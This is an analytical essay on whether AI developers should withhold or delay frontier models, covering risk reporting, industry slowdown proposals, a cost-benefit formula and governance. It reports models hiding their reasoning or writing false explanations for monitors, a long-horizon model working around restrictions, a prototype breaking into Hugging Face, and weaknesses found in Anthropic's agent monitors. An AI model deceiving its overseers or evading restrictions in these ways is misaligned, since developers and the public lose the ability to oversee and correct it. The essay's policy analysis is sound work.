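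Such reports could show competitors how a company builds its models, or that it has started training a new one. If competitors saw the company moving much more computing power to internal research, they might speed up their own research. Details of the company's safeguards could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade them. Testing internal models often enough to report on them also takes staff and computing power.

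Charnock and colleagues think developers can avoid most of these problems by publishing general summaries, sometimes after a delay, and confidentially giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. A company could report test scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Developers already disclose some of this. Anthropic, for example, reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview.

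Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, propose reducing the burden further with a single form of report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU's code. It would generally cover only a company's most capable or riskiest internal model. A developer would write one whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model, and would have to argue that the model was safe enough to use. This would fix the worst problem with quarterly summaries, which is that they may arrive after a model has already done months of work.

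Confidential reports protect trade secrets, but they leave the public dependent on officials who may lack the time or expertise to question what companies report. Charnock and colleagues also concede that confidentiality cannot fully protect a company's reputation if a regulator dislikes what it reads. They argue that developers still benefit from finding dangerous practices early. That is probably true of a practice that could cause a serious accident, but a company has less reason to report a shortcut that merely looks bad.

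Outside experts can also find problems that a company does not know it has. David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. He found several weaknesses that Anthropic did not know about and so could not have included in a quarterly summary.

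## Should a large developer withhold a capable model?

In November 2026, some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted their companies to keep new frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) described the debate, drawing on more than two dozen unnamed people who knew about it.

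Google's leaders had worried about what LaMDA might say to users, whereas these employees worried about whether anyone could control the new models. Mills's sources said the models had become hard to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false explanation for the people monitoring them. One researcher expected models smarter than people to "trick us successfully". These two dozen people may not be typical of companies that employ thousands, but some of them have seen models that the public has not.

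OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might hold back even if doing so harmed its own interests. Neither company promised to withhold a particular model.

Anthropic's reply is a good objection to the employees who want to limit the model to internal use. A model that can deceive its overseers is dangerous wherever it runs, and inside the company it may be able to change the code that trains its successor. The employees who want to stop training have a more consistent position, but it would require the company to give up far more.

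### Proposals to slow down together

Two days before Mills's report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed limits for the whole industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wanted developers to compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −ln *p* over a text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Lower scores are better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, and one that gave each 60% would score 0.51.

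Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" when OpenAI's models reached a score of about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what those capabilities would be. He wanted developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within them until developers reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example was a replacement for today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

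A shared limit needs a measure that is comparable across companies. Davidmanheim (2026) objected in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two companies' models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, with a total loss of 1,170. If one company splits the text into 1,300 tokens, its model's loss per token is 0.90. If the other splits it into 1,800, the figure is 0.65, and its model appears to have crossed a limit of 0.68. Developers could avoid this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

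A harder problem to fix is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Much of a model's ability now comes from the reinforcement learning that follows. Mowshowitz pointed out in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all the progress between them. He also quoted the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. If so, developers could agree on a limit without knowing whether it was anywhere near the score at which models become dangerous.

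Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Companies rarely publish such data, so the exchange is useful even if it never leads to an agreed limit.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, had already made a broader proposal. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies should improve their models more slowly, mainly because AI was now helping to build its successors and because of the break-in at Hugging Face. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that democratic countries and their companies agree on standards and a pace, and that governments then seek a deal with authoritarian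 states. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would also set a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

Anthropic has unilaterally slowed down a little. According to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, it postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Two weeks is enough for some extra tests, but Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for about three times as long before the company announced it.

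Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. They wanted developers to prove that their safeguards were adequate before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Their proposal was vaguer than Amodei's and gave no role to government, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, after several security incidents, and said it had lost some of its competitive position as a result.

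These proposals are mostly about training, whereas Google's decision on LaMDA was about release. The two are connected because a developer that trains more slowly has fewer dangerous models to withhold. An agreement would also remove the usual excuse for not waiting, that a competitor will go ahead anyway.

### The case for withholding

The argument for withholding a finished model has four premises:

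1. Releasing the model would add a serious risk.
2. The developer does not yet have adequate safeguards.
3. People can use the delay to prepare.
4. Nobody else will offer the same ability straight away.

To justify withholding a model, the risk has to go beyond what people can already do without it. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 without good evidence of such a risk, whereas Anthropic could point to working exploits that Mythos Preview had written and that its earlier models could not write. Such evidence is much easier to get for misuse than for loss of control. A public release makes it more likely that someone will use the model in an attack. It is less clear that a release makes a deceptive model more dangerous, because customers usually give it less access to important systems than its developer does.

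Whether safeguards are adequate depends partly on how much harmless use the developer is willing to block. Anthropic could release Fable 5 as early as it did partly because it let the safeguards reject many innocent questions about biology and chemistry. Before withholding a model completely, a developer should ask whether crude safeguards like these would be enough. They probably would not be enough if the danger came from the model's own behavior. For example, a filter for requests about viruses would not stop a model from getting around its restrictions to finish an ordinary programming task.

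A delay also has to give someone time to do something useful. Amodei wrote that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have answered "what would you do with the extra time?" Models then could not act as agents or deceive anyone very well, so he thought researchers would have learned little from studying them. He now believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the danger, because current models misbehave and researchers can study why. This is plausible, though Amodei has an interest in arguing that the right moment to slow down came only after his company had caught up with OpenAI.

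How much extra time helps depends on the danger. A software company can repair a known flaw within days, if it has the staff. Nobody can prepare a vaccine for every disease that a model might help someone design, so a delay of a few months does much less to prepare the world for biological weapons. The delay can still prevent attacks during those months.

The premise about competitors is usually the weakest. OpenAI released a model broadly comparable to Mythos Preview 16 days after Anthropic announced it, and open-weight models tend to follow within four to eight months. But withholding can still help if the competitor has better safeguards, charges more or reaches fewer people. Releasing a second dangerous model also gives criminals another set of safeguards to attack, and they need to defeat only one.

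The limits that Pachocki, Amodei and Altman proposed are meant to make this premise true. If the few companies at the frontier all wait, nobody can get the same ability elsewhere until the open-weight developers catch up. Such an agreement might therefore give the leading companies several months, but a longer delay would require China's developers to take part.

### The case against withholding

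OpenAI's main argument against long delays is what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of steadily better models so that society can adapt and the company can learn from each one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected a sudden leap to artificial general intelligence, so it made sense to treat even GPT-2 with great caution, as practice. OpenAI later came to expect a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, and to believe that the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

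This is partly true. Teachers, employers and security staff have learned a great deal about chatbots since 2022 that no laboratory could have taught them. But people adapt to small steps in capability, and the steps are getting larger. METR's researchers calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then. At the new pace, a six-month delay would cover as much progress on this measure as about three and a half years did before.

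This calculation is rough because the data come from OpenAI's own code and leave out reinforcement learning. Still, it supports a common objection to withholding, that a late release brings a larger jump. If a company trains two more generations of models while it withholds the first, the public eventually gets all the progress at once. The company can avoid this by releasing weaker versions in the meantime, or by slowing its training as well as its releases. The objection therefore applies mainly to a company that withholds its models but keeps improving them at full speed, which is roughly what limiting models to internal use would mean.

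Miles Brundage, who once led OpenAI's policy research, objected to iterative deployment for another reason. He thought OpenAI's account inclined the company to release a model unless it had undeniable proof of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A developer can hardly ever get such proof before a release, so the proof would come from harm to the public. OpenAI's account is a little more balanced than Brundage suggests, because it also allows for models whose risks are unacceptable. The company says it may restrict such models to trusted users, use them in constrained settings, or release only the tools and technologies they produce.

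Critics of withholding also argue that outsiders find faults that a company misses. Amazon's researchers, for example, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. But a company can learn a lot before releasing a model to the public. OpenAI gave a few employees access to a model built to work alone for long periods, and monitored it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model worked around restrictions where earlier models had stopped. The company's tests had not revealed this behavior. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole series of actions, and then restored limited access.

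OpenAI presented this as a success for iterative deployment, and it was, but the public had no part in it. The case supports expanding access in steps more than general availability. But employees of an AI company tend to use a model for programming and research, so they would probably not have discovered how a companion chatbot affects lonely teenagers. A developer also needs to include some outsiders who resemble its future users and watch what happens to them.

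People lose real benefits when a developer delays a model. Amodei wrote that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. For someone in that position, a delay of a few years takes away the entire benefit. However, a company can withhold a model and still share what it produces. An unreleased version of Claude helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, and everyone can read the proof. DeepMind did much the same when it published its protein predictions.

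Sharing results works best when the company knows which questions matter. It can run its model on 200 million proteins, but it can't guess what a rural doctor, a small manufacturer or a historian would ask. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic staff warn unreleased AI models are too powerful to release* (2026), which summarized Mills's report, mentions a compromise in which companies would sell work or science products that use a model without giving customers its full power. This would recover some of the lost benefits, but the companies would still decide which fields received them.

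Keeping the best models internal also concentrates power, because only the developer benefits from using them. This is true even if the developer withholds a model out of caution. It could reduce the problem by sharing access with universities, public bodies and competitors' safety researchers, and by letting outside evaluators watch how its own staff use the model.

Most of these objections are much stronger against keeping a model internal for years than against delaying its release for a few months while selected outsiders have access. They also give a developer a reason to say in advance how a delay will end, since an open-ended delay gradually becomes a private advantage for the developer.

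### How long is a delay worth it?

A simple formula shows how the arguments fit together. Suppose a developer delays a release by *D* months, and others need *L* months to catch up. Let *h* be the harm that the delay prevents each month until then, *g* the monthly value of the defenses that people build, *b* the benefits they lose each month, and *r* the added monthly risk from relying on the model internally. Then

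net value = *h* × min(*D*, *L*) + *g* × *D* − (*b* + *r*) × *D*.

The formula uses min(*D*, *L*), the smaller of the two, because the delay stops preventing misuse once others offer the same ability. In this example, *h* = 5, *g* = 1, *b* = 2 and *r* = 1. These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Catch-up time | 2-month delay | 4-month delay | 8-month delay | 12-month delay |
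|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a month | −1.5 | −5.5 | −13.5 | −21.5 |
| 4 months | 6 | 12 | 4 | −4 |
| 12 months | 6 | 12 | 24 | 36 |

If others catch up in four months, a four-month delay scores 20 + 4 − 12 = 12. An eight-month delay scores only 20 + 8 − 24 = 4, because the second four months prevent no more misuse but still deprive people of the model's benefits. If others need twelve months, the eight-month delay scores 40 + 8 − 24 = 24.

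The top row resembles the Mythos Preview case, if GPT-5.5 counts as having caught up. But GPT-5.5 was weaker at exploits and had safeguards, and Anthropic gave its partners access during the delay, so people lost fewer of the benefits and built more defenses. The resemblance therefore doesn't justify concluding that Anthropic's nine-week delay did more harm than good. It does show that a good reason for waiting can disappear quickly.

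Changing either of two other numbers can reverse the result. If the added internal risk rises from 1 to 4, each month of delay gains 6 and loses 6, so waiting has no net benefit even before others catch up. If defenders work much faster and *g* rises from 1 to 4, waiting remains worthwhile after others catch up, since each further month gains 4 and loses 3. A developer that withholds a model should therefore put a lot of effort into defenses and its own internal controls, because without either it is relying entirely on its lead.

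A developer doesn't know in advance how long competitors will take to catch up. Suppose four months and twelve months are equally likely. If the developer commits to a twelve-month delay, it scores −4 or 36, which averages 16. If it ends the delay when someone catches up, it scores 12 or 36, which averages 24. It therefore helps to review the decision whenever a competitor releases something similar. But a developer looking for an excuse to release will tend to conclude that someone has caught up, and the formula does not account for this.

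The formula leaves out other things too:

- **Disasters.** A certain loss of 5 points a month and a one-in-a-thousand monthly chance of losing 5,000 have the same average. Most people would pay more to avoid the second, especially if there is no recovering from it.
- **Uneven months.** Security teams may repair the worst flaws in the first weeks, while volunteers may barely have begun by then. A larger jump at the end of a long delay also adds a cost that grows with time.
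- **Who gains and who loses.** The people whom a delay protects from attacks are often not the ones who lose a useful tool. The developer's own revenue isn't in the formula at all, though it will certainly be on the minds of the people who decide.
- **Competitors' reactions.** Withholding a model can itself lengthen the catch-up time, and announcing it can shorten it.

Nobody can measure *h* or *r* well enough to base the decision on the formula alone. It is more useful for identifying what two people disagree about. For example, a supporter and an opponent of release may both expect others to catch up within weeks, but the opponent may expect more harm.

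### Six options

A developer has more choices than releasing a model or keeping it:

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everyone can benefit from the model and test it | Criminals can use it too | Safeguards have held up in outside tests, or similar models are already available |
| Restricted access | Defenders and researchers get a head start | The developer chooses who benefits, and access can leak | Identifiable people can use the time to reduce the danger |
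| A weaker public version | Most users get most of the benefits | Safeguards block harmless work and can fail | The danger is limited to a few subjects |
| Internal use only | Outside criminals have to steal the model | Power concentrates, and few outsiders can see what happens | For a short time, while the company tests the model and builds safeguards |
| No use at all | The model cannot act on anyone's systems | Researchers learn less about its faults, and thieves could still take the weights | The developer cannot reliably contain the model |
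| No training of a stronger model | There is no new model to steal, misuse or lose control of | Competitors may continue, and everyone loses the benefits | The developer has no credible way to control the next model |

If misuse is the main danger, restricted access together with a weaker public version is usually better than internal use alone. In the worked example, suppose restricted access prevents slightly less harm (4 a month rather than 5) but doubles the defenses to 2 and halves the lost benefits to 1. A four-month delay then scores 16 rather than 12. The advantage disappears if there is nobody to give access to, for example because no outside group can do much about the danger.

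If the danger comes from the model itself, releasing it to fewer customers is not enough. The developer should first cut off the model's access to the internet and to important code. If the model still escapes its restrictions, nobody should use it except to study the fault in isolation. OpenAI did something close to this when it shut down and encrypted the prototype that had broken into Hugging Face.

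The decision not to train a stronger model is the hardest to make alone. Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The complaint is fair because the choice between slowing down and stopping depends on that belief. Evan Hubinger, who leads tests of alignment methods at Anthropic, said in September that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

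A company without such a plan can still reasonably train a model slightly stronger than the last, if it has good evidence that its controls work at that level. It has much less reason to train a far stronger one. A temporary halt, like Anthropic's six-week postponement, is easier to defend than a permanent one, since the company gives up less and can say what it is waiting for.

### Who should decide?

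Company executives currently decide whether to release a model, and they have incentives to err in both directions. Releasing it brings in revenue, while using it internally can help the company get ahead in research. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by The Information that Anthropic's computing agreements over eleven months may have been worth up to $517 billion. A company with such commitments can't easily leave its best product unsold. Several employees also told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

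Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's own company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The leading company may choose a pace that suits its own interests. This doesn't make Amodei's proposal wrong, and Amodei does ask for legislation, but it is a good reason for someone else to set the limits.

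Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a person controls a decision only if they can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, stop the system and undo what it has done, and also have something to lose by failing to act. By this standard, an outside evaluator who can only warn the company does not have control. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask each company to name the person who can say no, give the date that person got the power, publish figures that others can check, and show that someone has used or tested the power to stop the system.

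They argue that the public should judge a company by how many of its decisions changed after someone challenged them, not by how often it stops. If a decision turns out badly, they want a review to judge how the company made it, not the outcome. Otherwise executives may avoid scandal by releasing nothing useful, much as a surgeon can keep his death rate down by refusing very sick patients.

Their first step only requires a company to publish information, so the company could take it without slowing down or waiting for its competitors. The step would also have helped establish who overruled the reviewers who opposed releasing Bard. But a named executive still works for the company and may approve a dangerous release for the same reasons as an unnamed one.

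A sensible division of power between a developer and an outside body would depend on what the developer wants to do. The developer should be free to withhold a model from the public briefly without permission, because speed matters when it discovers a new danger and a short delay is easy to reverse. It should have to give the outside body its reasons and a date for reviewing the decision, so that it can't quietly turn a precaution into a permanent advantage. The outside body should be able to stop the developer from releasing a model that has crossed a dangerous threshold, or from using such a model extensively inside the company.

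Governments are the obvious choice to provide such a body, since they can compel a company to obey and voters can remove them. But they also have their own interests. US agencies used Mythos while officials were deciding who else could have it, so the people who review a model should not work for the agencies that want to use it. The reviewers would need enough technical skill to question the company's evidence. They would also have to work quickly, because a review can prevent very little misuse if competitors catch up before it ends.

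Setting some limits before anyone is under pressure would also help. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention stock exchanges, which halt trading automatically when prices pass a preset level. For AI, the trigger could be a model that escapes its test environment or hides its actions from a monitor. The developer would then have to stop using the model until the outside body agreed that the company had fixed the problem, whatever its competitors were doing.
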